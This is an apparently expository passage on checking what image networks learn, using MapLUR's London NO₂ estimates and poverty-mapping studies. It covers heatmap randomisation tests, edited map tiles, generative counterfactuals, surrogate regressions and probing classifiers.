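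The two findings may be easier to reconcile than they seem. Itazuri and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye, kept their colours and used a different family of networks. They also accept that heatmaps from random networks can be easy to interpret, but they attribute this to convolution rather than to a fault in the method. In their account, an untrained network recovers the input image, and training then makes the relevant pixels stand out. If so, the heatmap would depend on the weights, but a sensible-looking heatmap would still not prove that the network had learned anything. They recommend comparing each heatmap with a suitable baseline, and MapLUR's heatmaps need the same comparison.

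A method can also pass the test and still be useless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, calls randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. Random noise, for example, changes completely every time, so it passes any test that only requires change, but it explains nothing. A method that passes may also be no help with a particular task, such as finding a shortcut nobody suspected, which a 2022 study of unknown spurious signals examined.

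The choice of similarity measure also matters. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the cascading test on several networks, using 565 photographs. One of the methods tested is LIME, which divides an image into patches, hides some of them and records how the output changes. On two of the networks, LIME's heatmaps from before and after full randomisation agreed little about which pixels mattered most, but their edges still had a correlation of about 0.86. The edges matched because LIME computes its patches from the image, so the outlines stay the same whatever the network has learned. A researcher who compared only the outlines would wrongly conclude that LIME had ignored the network.

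The control is still not difficult to report. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a network that recognises plant diseases from photographs of leaves, includes one for its Grad-CAM heatmaps. The trained network's heatmaps are sharply localised, but randomising the network's final stages makes them almost uniform, and they no longer correspond to the leaf. This rules out the possibility that the heatmaps merely trace the leaf's outline, though it does not prove that the network uses the symptoms a plant pathologist would use.

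### Satellite images are harder to explain than photographs

Most attribution methods come from research on everyday photographs. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, used ten measures of explanation quality to test five of these methods on satellite and aerial images. They cite a review of about 200 remote-sensing papers on explainable AI, only 16 of which evaluated their explanations with numerical measures. The rest mostly judged the explanations by eye.

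The researchers' networks identified land-use and land-cover classes, such as forest or farmland, in three datasets covering ten European countries; parts of Thailand, Indonesia and India; and parts of China. Grad-CAM performed best overall, and the researchers recommend it as a general starting point. They did not test guided backpropagation, so their results don't directly support or undermine MapLUR's heatmaps.

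They did find problems that affect anyone who reads a heatmap of land use. A photograph of a dog usually has a background, but an aerial image has none, and one class may fill most of it. Hiding part of that class may then make little difference to the network's prediction. In one image, they covered part of a field with a black rectangle, and the network's confidence that the image showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The rest of the field was still visible, and the network had probably not been trained on landscapes with black rectangles.

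Grad-CAM has difficulty with scattered objects. It averages the gradient over a whole grid, so if two objects affect the output to different degrees, the average blends their effects. Klotz and colleagues mention a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM highlighted only one. It could have the same problem in a city with several main roads.

Researchers usually decide whether a heatmap agrees with expert knowledge by measuring its overlap with a land-cover map. One overlap measure is the share of the heatmap's highest-scoring pixels that fall on the class in question. If farmland fills the entire image, even a meaningless heatmap scores a perfect 1. Klotz and colleagues also tested how reliable each measure was by checking whether its scores stayed steady under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The two overlap measures came last, with 0.51 and 0.52 out of 1, while the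 best measure reached 0.79.

They included random noise as a comparison, and its overlap scores are surprisingly close to Grad-CAM's:

| Dataset | Grad-CAM: share of top pixels on the right class | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ten European countries | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Thailand, Indonesia and India | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| China | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Noise gets an overlap of 0.59, so a score of 0.74 is less impressive than it seems. Noise does well because the classes are large, so even randomly chosen pixels often land on the right one. In the European and Chinese datasets, Grad-CAM scores barely higher than noise. This may be because the networks used pixels outside the class, such as the sea around a ship, or because Grad-CAM was too blurry to follow the boundaries, and the overlap score can't distinguish between the two.

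Klotz and colleagues warn that even a reliable measure may not be valid, because there is no correct heatmap to compare with. Their random noise also got the best scores, about 0.97 on average, on a test of whether heatmaps for different classes differ.

### Income and land use in five French cities

Steininger and colleagues judged by eye whether MapLUR's heatmaps followed roads and land use. In *Interpretable Socioeconomic Status Inference from Aerial Imagery through Urban Patterns*, Abitbol and Karsai (2020) used networks to estimate the socioeconomic status of places in five French cities from aerial photographs. They then calculated how well the networks' heatmaps matched an official land-use map.

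The study combined three public datasets. The French national mapping agency supplied the photographs, and the national statistics institute supplied a detailed map of income. Land use came from the Urban Atlas, a European dataset that divides cities into areas such as housing, industry and green space. The land-use map was never given to the networks and was used only to interpret the heatmaps afterwards.

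Neural networks can infer socioeconomic information from overhead images, but their estimates alone don't show which visual features the networks used. Abitbol and Karsai wanted the heatmaps to show those features.

They made the heatmaps with Guided Grad-CAM and added up the scores, or activation, within each type of land use. A large area will collect more activation than a small one even if the network has no preference, so they corrected for size:

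activation ratio = Aᵤ ÷ (Fᵤ × A)

Here Aᵤ is the activation on land use u, Fᵤ is the share of the area that u covers, and A is the total activation. If housing covers 40% of the area and receives 60% of the activation, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The ratio would be 1 if activation were spread evenly over the area.

The correction stops large classes from scoring well by default, but it limits what the ratio can show about them. A class can receive at most all of the activation, so the highest possible ratio is 1 ÷ Fᵤ. A class that covers 80% of the area can reach only 1.25, while one that covers 5% could reach 20. If a class fills the entire image, its ratio is always 1. Ratios for common and rare types of land are therefore hard to compare directly.

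Abitbol and Karsai then compared the ratios with the actual link between land use and income. For Marseille, for example, they calculated how likely each type of land was to lie in the poorest or richest fifth of the income distribution. They compared this with the activation on each type in images the network had rated poor or rich. A network that worked like a regression on land use should concentrate its activation on the types that best separate rich areas from poor ones.

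The networks' activation was concentrated on housing, and its distribution over other types of land did not match how those types actually correlate with income. Abitbol and Karsai conclude that the networks did not use the correlations between land use and socioeconomic status to make their predictions.

If the heatmaps are right, the networks estimated income without following the pattern that a land-use table would suggest, so a successful network need not have rediscovered the experts' features. This could still be a sensible method, because the size of a building, the spacing between buildings or a swimming pool may reveal more about residents' income than the distance to an industrial estate. The Urban Atlas cannot show whether the networks used such details, because they vary within a single type of land use.

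The heatmaps may also be wrong. Guided Grad-CAM was one of the two methods that failed the test by Adebayo and colleagues, and it inherits guided backpropagation's tendency to highlight edges. Residential areas, with their roofs, walls, driveways and garden fences, have far more edges than fields or lakes. Housing might therefore show extra activation whatever the network had learned. This is an inference from how the method behaves elsewhere, and Abitbol and Karsai's results do not establish it.

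The effect would not have to be large. Suppose again that housing covers 40% of the area, and that its edges make each pixel there 2.25 times as bright as a pixel elsewhere. Housing then has 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9 units of activation, and everything else has 0.6. Housing's share of the activation is 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 60%. The ratio of that share to its share of the area is 60% ÷ 40% = 1.5, the same as before, even though the network has no preference for housing.

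Edges may not be the whole explanation. An edge detector should also find plenty to mark in woods, because treetops look rough from above, and in railway yards and car parks, which have many sharp lines. Guided Grad-CAM also includes the Grad-CAM map, which did respond to randomisation and may have directed the activation towards housing because the model relied on housing.

Repeating the calculation with an untrained network would help separate the two explanations. That network's ratio would replace 1 as the baseline. If housing scored 1.5 in the trained network and 1.4 in the untrained one, its apparent importance would mostly be a product of the method. If the untrained network's ratio were near 1, the finding that the networks concentrated on housing would be much more convincing.

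## Editing the map: what changes when a road is added, widened or moved

As well as using heatmaps, Steininger and colleagues drew artificial map tiles, fed them to MapLUR and recorded the NO₂ estimates. Because they controlled everything on a tile, they could add, widen or move a road while keeping the rest the same. This kind of edited-input test gives stronger evidence of what a network uses than a heatmap does.

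### Why a measured change is better evidence

An edited-input test needs only the network, with no second algorithm that could be wrong about what mattered. If f(x) is the estimate for the original tile x, and f(x′) is the estimate for the edited tile x′, then

effect of the edit = f(x′) − f(x).

A trained network gives the same output every time it receives the same tile, so only the edit can explain a difference. The difference also shows whether the edit raised or lowered the estimate, and by how much, in the estimate's own unit. For example, adding a park to a tile could show whether parks lower MapLUR's pollution estimates or have no effect on them, which guided backpropagation could not show.

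An untrained network would also be unlikely to pass this test. With random weights, adding a main road would be about as likely to lower the output as to raise it, and the size of the change would be unrelated to real concentrations. A rise of a realistic size therefore suggests that training had an effect.

Researchers who work with street photographs make the same distinction. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (Tang and Law, 2026) describes heatmaps and similar methods as largely correlational, because they identify features associated with a score without testing whether changing those features changes the score. *Explaining holistic image regressors and classifiers in urban analytics with plausible counterfactuals* (Law, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2023) points out that a heatmap marks the regions that matter but does not show how the output could change.

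### Tiles with and without a road

Steininger and colleagues filled whole tiles with the colour OpenStreetMap uses for one type of land or one class of road. They then drew a trunk road or a motorway across each land tile. "Neutral" is the map's plain background. The estimates below are in µg/m³, and each increase is the difference between two estimates.

| What fills the tile | No road | With a trunk road | Increase | With a motorway | Increase |
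|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial land | 37.71 | 61.70 | 23.99 | 60.04 | 22.33 |
| Residential land | 38.29 | 50.94 | 12.65 | 48.48 | 10.19 |
| Commercial land | 38.72 | 59.73 | 21.01 | 64.18 | 25.46 |
| Park | 38.87 | 64.14 | 25.27 | 46.05 | 7.18 |
| Forest | 39.27 | 57.94 | 18.67 | 54.21 | 14.94 |
| Water | 41.66 | 59.62 | 17.96 | 53.45 | 11.79 |
| Neutral | 42.06 | 58.62 | 16.56 | 55.00 | 12.94 |
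| Motorway | 47.23 | – | – | – | – |
| Trunk road | 80.63 | – | – | – | – |

The estimate rose in all 14 cases where the team added a road. A trunk road added 19.4 µg/m³ on average and a motorway 15.0. The NO₂ values in the team's dataset have a standard deviation of 15.02, so adding one main road raises the estimate by about as much as a London site typically differs from the average. An air pollution expert would predict this. It supports premise 1, that the output varies with roads and land use, much better than the heatmaps did, but only the part about roads.

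### Land use does not follow the experts' order

Before running the test, Steininger and colleagues expected the estimates for different types of land to reflect how many NO₂ sources each usually has. Their example was that industrial areas usually contribute more pollution than parks.

MapLUR's estimates for the tiles without a road do not match this. Industrial land has the lowest estimate, 1.16 µg/m³ below a park and 3.95 below open water. The seven estimates span only 4.35 µg/m³, from industrial to neutral land, which is less than a third of the dataset's standard deviation. The team notes that the type of land makes little difference when there is no road, but does not comment on the order.

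The narrow range is defensible because even the cleanest parts of central London have a lot of background pollution. The lowest concentration among the 4,500 sampled points is 37.17 µg/m³, and the estimate for industrial land is only 0.54 µg/m³ higher. If a place without traffic can hardly be cleaner than this, the network's estimates for parks and factories can differ only slightly.

The team's linear regression is consistent with this. The candidate variables included the areas of industrial, commercial and residential land nearby, but the selection procedure kept only the length of big streets within 50 metres and the distances to the nearest industrial site and traffic signal. In this dataset, then, the type of land immediately around a point may add little to a model that already includes roads.

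The network's errors on the real map also suggest that it gives similar estimates for places without roads. Steininger and colleagues found that it tends to overestimate pollution where levels are very low and underestimate it away from roads. A network that gave every tile without roads about the same estimate would make both errors.

The order looks more sensible when a road is present, as is usual in central London. Averaged over the two road types, the estim
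is highest for commercial land (62.0 µg/m³) and industrial land (60.9), followed by neutral land (56.8), water (56.5), forest (56.1) and parks (55.1). This is roughly what the team expected, apart from residential land, which comes last at 49.7. But each figure averages only two estimates, and the two for parks are 18 µg/m³ apart, with a park getting the highest estimate of any land type beside a trunk road and the lowest beside a motorway.

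Steininger and colleagues write in their discussion that MapLUR's output relies heavily on features "such as streets or commercially used areas". The table supports this for streets, but the evidence for commercial areas is much weaker. The estimate for commercial land is slightly below that for a park when there is no road, ranks third with a trunk road, and ranks first only with a motorway.

### Motorways that the network had probably never met

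MapLUR predicts 80.63 µg/m³ for a tile full of trunk road but only 47.23 µg/m³ for a tile full of motorway. Trunk road also adds more to the prediction than motorway does on six of the seven types of land. This is odd, because motorways are built for more traffic. Steininger and colleagues report the difference but do not explain it.

The likely explanation is that the training area had no motorways. The team took its points from a rectangle about 8.1 km wide and 5.6 km high, running roughly from Paddington to Whitechapel. The M1 starts about 10 km north-west of Charing Cross and the M4 starts in Chiswick, both well outside the rectangle. The Westway, an elevated road that ends near Paddington, opened as a motorway but lost that status in 2000, before the year of the NO₂ values, 2013. However, the team's description of the heatmaps mentions motorways, so some example tiles may have come from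 elsewhere.

If so, the motorway figures show how the network handles a colour that was absent from its training data. The file *road-colors.yaml* in openstreetmap-carto, OpenStreetMap's standard style, lists motorway, trunk, primary and secondary roads in order of importance and assigns them colours along a range of hues that starts near red. If the colours are evenly spaced, their hues are about 10, 42, 74 and 106 degrees on a colour wheel where red is 0, so the motorway colour is one step past the trunk colour, towards red.

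MapLUR predicted less NO₂ for motorways than for trunk roads, though still much more than for no road at all. Motorways are drawn in a redder colour, so the network had not simply learned that redder roads mean more NO₂. It seems to have learned that the trunk colour goes with high pollution in central London and to treat the motorway colour as a weaker version of it. The artificial tiles did not include primary roads, secondary roads or ordinary streets. These are far more common in a city centre, so it would be useful to know what MapLUR predicts for them.

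### Wider roads and more distant roads

Steininger and colleagues tested the effect of road area by drawing a straight trunk road through the centre of a neutral tile and varying its width. The estimate tended to rise as the road got wider, steeply at first and then more slowly, like a logarithm. Horizontal and vertical roads gave similar curves, which the team expected because it had flipped and transposed the images during training.

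The first table is consistent with this curve. A neutral tile gets 42.06 µg/m³ without a road, 58.62 with a trunk road and 80.63 when trunk road covers everything. One road therefore adds 16.56 µg/m³, which is 43% of the 38.57 that full coverage adds. On an 80-metre tile, a straight road would have to be 34 metres wide to cover 43% of the area, so the first strip of road almost certainly raises the value more than later ones.

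In the distance test, the team moved a trunk road away from the centre of the tile one pixel at a time, keeping its width the same. The estimate fell with distance, and the correlation between the two was always below −0.6. The decline was nonlinear, and a squared term improved the fit.

The direction is right, since NO₂ falls with distance from traffic, but a correlation close to −0.6 would be weak for a test with no measurement noise. If a road's effect decayed exponentially to a twentieth of its original size across the tile, its correlation with distance would still be about −0.94. A value near −0.6 would mean that the estimate levelled off early or rose again in places, and an expert would want to see where.

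Part of the fall may also come from convolution, which gives central pixels more influence even without training. Running the distance test on untrained copies would show how large that part is.

### What the artificial tiles cannot settle

Most of these tiles are unlike anything in the training data. A plain blue tile can occur in the middle of the Thames, and a nearly plain green one in Hyde Park, but a tile full of trunk road would need a road at least 80 metres wide. Networks can respond strangely to unfamiliar images, such as the field with a black rectangle in Klotz and colleagues' tests.

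In the motorway column, six of the seven tiles with a single motorway get higher estimates than the tile that is all motorway. Industrial land with a motorway, for example, gets 60.04 µg/m³, against 47.23 for the all-motorway tile. This is strange, because if motorway pixels raise the estimate, the all-motorway tile should get the highest one. The network may respond to the boundary between the road and the land beside it, which the all-motorway tile lacks. Or its output for a uniform tile in an unfamiliar colour may mean very little.

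Another objection is that the network may respond to colours rather than roads. The tile with the highest estimate, 80.63 µg/m³, is a flat patch of the colour used for trunk roads, with no lines, edges or junctions. So at least for trunk roads, colour alone is enough to raise the estimate. This hardly matters while the map style and road classification stay the same, because the colour appears only on trunk roads. It would matter on a map that used the same colour for something else.

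Changing one thing at a time can also mislead, because the effect of a feature may depend on what surrounds it. In a linear regression without special terms, a trunk road would add the same amount everywhere. In MapLUR, it adds twice as much on a park as on residential land. The standard way to measure this takes four tiles:

interaction = f(both) − f(land only) − f(road only) + f(neither)

With the neutral tile as the "neither" case, the interaction between industrial land and a trunk road is 61.70 − 37.71 − 58.62 + 42.06 = 7.43 µg/m³. For residential land and a trunk road, it is −3.91 µg/m³. Both would be 0 if the effects simply added together.

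Whether industrial land raises MapLUR's estimate depends on the road. The estimate for industrial land is 4.35 µg/m³ lower than for neutral land when there is no road, but 3.08 µg/m³ higher when there is a trunk road. Steininger and colleagues recognised that the combination of land use and roads matters, and they see this as an advantage over simpler models. It is also a reason not to summarise the network as following land use.

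Changing one feature at a time can fail to show that a network uses it if another feature carries the same information. Imagine a network whose estimate is 40 + 20 × the larger of two signals, one for the colour of a road and one for its width. On a main road both signals are 1, and the estimate is 60. If the road is only repainted or only narrowed, the estimate stays at 60 because the other signal is still 1. Doing both lowers it to 40. A researcher who tried each edit separately would wrongly conclude that the network used neither colour nor width.

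The team trained 40 networks but does not say how many of them produced these estimates. The large effects of roads would probably be similar with a different network, since all the networks learned from the same tiles. The order of the types of land might change, however, because neighbours in the list mostly differ by well under 1 µg/m³. A different random start could put parks below industrial land.

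### Better tests of the same network

Editing real tiles would address the worry about unfamiliar images. Steininger and colleagues rendered their own tiles from OpenStreetMap records, using a slightly modified style without text labels, so they could have changed one record, such as downgrading a trunk road to a residential street, and rendered the tile again. The result would look like an ordinary map, with the same buildings, parks and junctions.

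Doing this for every test tile with a trunk road would give an average effect:

average effect = (1/n) × Σ [f(x′ᵢ) − f(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of tiles, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the original and edited versions of tile i. The spread of the changes is worth reporting too, because an average change of −10 µg/m³ could mean −10 on every tile, or −25 on half the tiles and +5 on the other half. An expert would worry about the second pattern.

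For London, the correct change can be calculated, because the NO₂ values come from a dispersion model. Whoever runs that model could remove the same road's traffic and recalculate the concentration. If, for example, the dispersion model gave a fall of 6 µg/m³ and MapLUR a fall of 15, MapLUR's figure would wrongly include pollution from other sources that tend to be near trunk roads.

Researchers could separate the effects of colour and shape by testing four additions to a real tile: a line and a square of equal area, each in the trunk-road colour and in the white of a side street. If the trunk-coloured square raised the pollution estimate as much as the trunk-coloured line, shape would make no difference. They could also swap the colours of trunk and secondary roads across the whole test set, without retraining the network. If the estimates followed the colours, the network would rate busy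 trunk roads as fairly clean. Any remaining tendency to rate them as polluted would have to come from something else, such as their width or the buildings along them.

All of these tests are quick to repeat, because running a trained network takes far less time than training it. MapLUR can process all of central London, more than 113,000 cells, in 35 seconds. Results from 40 networks make it easy to judge a finding such as "industry scores below parks", which probably comes from the data if it holds in 38 of them but is an accident of training if it holds in only 21.

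### Editing photographs with generative models

Map tiles are easy to edit because software draws them from records. To remove a road from a photograph, which has no such records, a researcher has to invent what would be there instead. Early tests blurred the area or filled it with noise. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) objected that this creates images far from the training data. They proposed using a generative model, a network that produces images, to fill the gap with something plausible given its surroundings.

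Generative models also made it possible to run the test backwards. The researcher picks a new output, and an algorithm searches for a similar image that would produce it. Law and colleagues did this for street photographs. Their system compresses a photograph into a short list of numbers, z, from which another network can redraw the scene. A regression M predicts a property, such as the amount of trees, from z. The algorithm then looks for a new list, z′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

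(M(z′) − T)² + λ × (sum of the absolute changes from z to z′)

T is the target value, and λ sets how strongly the second term keeps the new scene close to the original. Without that term, a request for many more trees might turn the street into a forest. Law and colleagues acknowledge that their images had limited realism. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) uses diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, to produce counterfactual images for networks that, like MapLUR, predict a number.

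A backwards search can reveal a feature nobody thought to test, but the new image may differ from the old one in several ways. Specifying the edit is a simpler way to find out whether a network uses a particular feature. Tang and Law did this with 50 street scenes from five cities. For each scene, a model proposed up to five small changes, such as removing litter, repainting a crossing or adding greenery. An image editor made each change, and another model checked that the result was realistic, showed the same place and differed only in the intended part. Of 250 proposed edits, 177 passed.

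They then measured how each edit changed the output of a network that rates how safe a street looks on a scale of 0 to 10. Adding greenery raised the score by 0.65 on average. Pruning overgrown trees, which planners recommend because it opens up sightlines, lowered it by 0.25, although with only 14 edits the true effect could be zero or positive. Tang and Law suspect that the network follows a simple rule that more green means safer. As with the industrial tiles in London, the edited-input test showed that the network used a familiar feature, but not in the way experts would expect. Someone who saw only a heatmap highlighting the trees could have missed this mismatch.

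Edits can also change the output a great deal without changing anything that matters. Elgendy and Mall (2026), in *From Pixels to Policy*, compared several ways of editing aerial and street images to improve a network's score. On aerial images, one method cut the predicted risk of fatal crashes from about 86 to 13 points out of 100. This method follows the scoring network's gradient, so it makes whatever changes move the output, whether or not they make sense. A language model that judged the images gave these edits only 27 out of 100 for realism. In the paper's aerial example of this method, the main change was a stronger green. Elgendy and Mall's own system, which makes local edits that a planner might consider, lowered the predicted crash risk by 4 points and scored 67 for realism.

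They also asked five specialists in urban planning and policy to compare edited street scenes. The specialists thought the new system's images better showed the intended quality, such as liveliness or beauty, in 61% of comparisons with the gradient-based method. The scoring networks' results matched that preference in only 10%. Elgendy and Mall hope an image editor and a scoring network can together stand in for a city simulation. The disagreement is a problem for that idea, because an edited image only shows how a change would affect the network's score, and people may react differently.

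Real changes offer a useful check. Elgendy and Mall scored places that had actually been redesigned, with additions such as extended kerbs and plants. The beauty score rose by 24% on average and the safety score by 12%. No generator was involved, so at least the direction of these results does not depend on the quality of generated images.

### Errors that come from the editor

When x′ is a generated image, the difference between f(x′) and f(x) includes the effect of every change the editor made, intended or not. *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for editors of satellite and aerial images, lists typical faults outside the edited area, including shifted backgrounds, redrawn structures and altered textures. Elgendy and Mall had similar trouble, and one of their two editors often failed quality checks on aerial images.

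Adding vehicles to an image can also be harder than removing them. In *TrafficImag* (2026), which tests edits of roadside scenes, one current editor succeeded in 90.0% of removals but only 76.7% of additions. An added vehicle has to match the lane, scale and light. A researcher testing whether a network responds to traffic may therefore get cleaner results by removing vehicles than by adding them.

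A dummy edit, in which the editor redraws an area without changing its content, would help separate the editor's influence from the effect of the intended change. Suppose adding trees to a stretch of pavement raises a safety score by 0.6, but a dummy edit of the same stretch raises it by 0.4. Only about 0.2 of the increase could then be due to the trees. Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area would also remove errors from unintended changes there, though it might leave a visible seam.

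Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object more generally that a generative edit explains one black box with another, which makes it hard to tell whether an effect comes from the generator or the classifier. Their method edits medical images without a generator. On the datasets they tested, it changed the classifier's predictions while keeping the images closer to the originals than generative methods did. Researchers can also rearrange real pixels. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026), moving a building into a different neighbourhood changed the decisions of every model tested, even though the building itself looked exactly the same.

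## How much of a model's output known features account for

Adding a main road to an artificial tile raised MapLUR's estimate by 7 to 25 µg/m³. On ordinary tiles, roads and land use vary together with everything else on the map, so tests on artificial tiles do not show how much of the variation in the estimates comes from each. Premise 3 is that known features account for most of the network's output. A researcher can test it by trying to predict the outputs from those features alone.

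### Surrogate regression and the remainder

A surrogate regression uses the hand-crafted features of land-use regression to predict the network's estimate of NO₂, instead of NO₂ itself. If f(x) is the network's estimate for tile x and s(x) is the surrogate's prediction of that estimate, then

remainder(x) = f(x) − s(x)

surrogate R² = 1 − (sum of squared remainders) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the network's estimates from their mean).

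The true pollution level appears in neither formula, because the aim is to describe what the network does, including its mistakes.

Suppose the network estimates 30, 40, 50 and 60 µg/m³ for four tiles, and a surrogate that uses only road length and land use estimates 36, 38, 46 and 60. The remainders are −6, 2, 4 and 0, and their squares add up to 56. The network's estimates differ from their mean of 45 by 15, 5, 5 and 15, and those squares add up to 500. The surrogate R² is 1 − 56/500 ≈ 0.89, so known features account for about 89% of the variation in these estimates. The first tile is worth examining because the network's estimate is 6 µg/m³ lower than the surrogate's.

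The researcher should fit the surrogate on some tiles and score it on others, since a regression with enough features can match any small set of numbers. The type of surrogate also matters. In MapLUR, a trunk road adds twice as much to the output on a park as on residential land. A random forest would capture this better than a plain linear surrogate, which cannot reproduce the difference and would leave it in the remainder, where it would look like an unknown feature.

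Even with a good surrogate, the remainder is a mixture that may include finer measurements of known features (such as the exact position of a road within the 50-metre circle), harmless map details such as street curvature, accidents of training, and shortcuts. Averaging the estimates of many networks, such as the 40 trained for MapLUR, would remove most of the accidents. Plotting the remainders on a map would help identify the other components, because a cluster of high values in one district would suggest a cue specific to that district. Checking whether the remainder makes predictions more accurate would not identify a shortcut, because a shortcut also improves accuracy on data from the same source.

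A high surrogate R² can also mislead. Steininger and colleagues gave their comparison models features that included the distance to the nearest motorway, which lies kilometres beyond the edge of MapLUR's tiles. That distance could still help a surrogate predict MapLUR's estimates, because it changes gradually across London, as do many other things. It would then look as if the network responds to something its input does not show. The features in a surrogate should therefore come from inside the tile, and an edited-input test is still needed to establish what the network uses.

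The team had almost everything it needed for a surrogate regression, including the lengths of big and local streets and the areas of three types of land within 50 and 100 metres of each point. Its random forest took about 11 seconds to train on the simulated NO₂ values, and training it on MapLUR's estimates would have taken about as long. The published comparison compares each model's estimates only with the simulated values, not with the other models' estimates.

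### Why equal accuracy is not agreement

The accuracy scores don't show how much of MapLUR's output known features account for. The random forest, which uses only known features, had an RMSE of 8.119 µg/m³ and MapLUR had 8.002, but two models can be about equally accurate and still make different predictions.

The scores do not support this. At any test point, the true value cancels out when one error is subtracted from the other, so the gap between two predictions equals the gap between their errors. Let a and b be the two RMSEs and c the correlation between the errors, calculated without first subtracting their means. The root mean square difference D between the two sets of predictions follows from

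D² = a² + b² − 2 × c × a × b.

Treating the two published averages as the errors of a single pair of models gives these values:

| Correlation between the errors | Typical difference between the predictions (µg/m³) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.117 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 11.4 |
| −1 | 16.121 |

If their errors were unrelated, the two models would differ from each other by more than either differs from the truth. The bottom row is very unlikely in practice, because both models lack the traffic counts behind the London inventory and so probably make many of the same mistakes. But the accuracy scores alone don't rule out any row. R² scores of 0.662 and 0.673 guarantee only that one model's predictions account for at least about 11% of the variation in the other's.

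A study of poverty in Mexico shows that similarly accurate models can make predictions that differ a lot. Babenko, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Poverty Mapping Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to estimate the poverty rates of municipalities from satellite images. They also predicted poverty from land cover, which was itself estimated from satellite images. For 109 municipalities left out of training, the network's predictions had an R² of 0.47 and the land-cover predictions had an R² of 0.49. Combining them raised R² to 0.57, which would not have happened if the two sets of predictions had been the same.

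These three numbers allow a rough estimate of what a surrogate regression would have found. When two predictors have about the same R², their combined R² is approximately 2 × R² ÷ (1 + r), where r is the correlation between them. With an individual R² of about 0.48 and a combined R² of 0.57, r is about 0.68 and r² is 0.47, so land cover would account for a little under half of the variation in the network's predictions. For the 51 rural municipalities, where the combined R² was 0.64, the same calculation gives only a quarter. These estimates come from small samples and treat all the land-cover variables as a single predictor. Still, they suggest that premise 3 would have failed in Mexico if the list of known features had contained only land cover.

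### Information a network encodes but does not use

Researchers can also look for known features inside the network, usually with a probing classifier, or probe. They freeze the trained network, record the internal numbers it computes for each image, and train a small second model to predict a property from those numbers, such as whether the image shows residential land. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the property, but the network's output may not depend on it.

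Suppose a tiny network computes two internal numbers, one for roads and one for parks, and its estimate is 30 + 10 × road + 0 × park. A probe could detect parks perfectly from the second number, yet adding or removing a park would not change the estimate.

Most research on probes concerns networks that process language. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says a main limitation of the method is that researchers train the probe separately from the original network, so they can't infer anything from the probe's accuracy about the task that network performs. One reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, is that a network may carry information left over from earlier processing that its later layers never use.

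Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One network was trained only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help it, and another on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. A probe then identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy for the first network and 82.9% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

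Much of that information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which are lists of numbers that an earlier training process had assigned to each word. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on one type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Networks for satellite images often start from weights trained on everyday photographs, so a probe may find features in them that are unrelated to pollution or poverty.

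A probe could detect land use in MapLUR even if the network made no use of it. A park on the map is a patch of one colour, and the network's first layers probably preserve most of the colour information. A probe could therefore detect parks in those layers even if later layers ignored them, and probably also in an untrained copy of the network. Belinkov reports that studies of language networks have found considerable information even in randomised versions, so an untrained network is a sensible baseline for probes as well as for heatmaps.

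A more direct test is to erase the property from the model's internal numbers and see how the output changes. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues did this with grammatical properties such as parts of speech. Removing properties that a probe could read easily did not always affect the model's performance much. But in an earlier experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's internal numbers, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. So probes sometimes find information that a model uses, but an intervention is needed to show whether the model uses it.

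### Early evidence from poverty mapping

Xie, Jean and colleagues (2015), in *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping*, trained a network on 150,000 daytime images of Africa to predict how bright each place is at night. For individual filters, they then collected the 25 images that produced the strongest response. Some filters responded mainly to roads, others to urban areas, farmland or water, although no one had labelled these features for the network. These images show what the filters respond to, but they don't measure how much of the network's output those features account for.

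This 2015 result is good evidence that the network encoded roads. But the poverty estimates came from a separate regression on 4,096 numbers from the network's last layer. The pictures of filter responses don't show how much, if at all, the road filter affected those estimates.

Sarmadi, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*, called this kind of evidence anecdotal. They suspected that a network trained only on everyday photographs would have shown much the same filter responses. In their own tests, they cut images into squares and shuffled them, blurred images and removed colours, then measured the effect on wealth predictions for 608 places in Tanzania. Predictions were almost as good as usual when the images kept only details about 20 to 30 metres across. Buildings and roads are that size, but so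 are many other things, so this kind of test narrows down the candidate features without identifying one.

### Taking location embeddings apart

Another drawback of probing, which Belinkov also points out, is that researchers have to choose a property before they can look for it. With some newer methods, researchers first break a network's internal numbers into simpler parts and then try to name the parts.

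In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to location encoders. A location encoder is a network that takes a latitude and longitude and returns an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that describes the place. It usually learns from images taken at known locations, and researchers use its embeddings to predict temperature, air quality and other quantities. The embeddings are hard to interpret because none corresponds to a single picture that a person could inspect.

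The first method was a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that translates an embedding x into a new list z, in which only a few entries are not zero, and then rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum:

x̂ = z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + b

Each c is a direction the autoencoder learned, and b is a constant. Betti and colleagues allowed about 20 non-zero entries per place. If the rebuilt embedding is close to the original, those entries hold most of its content.

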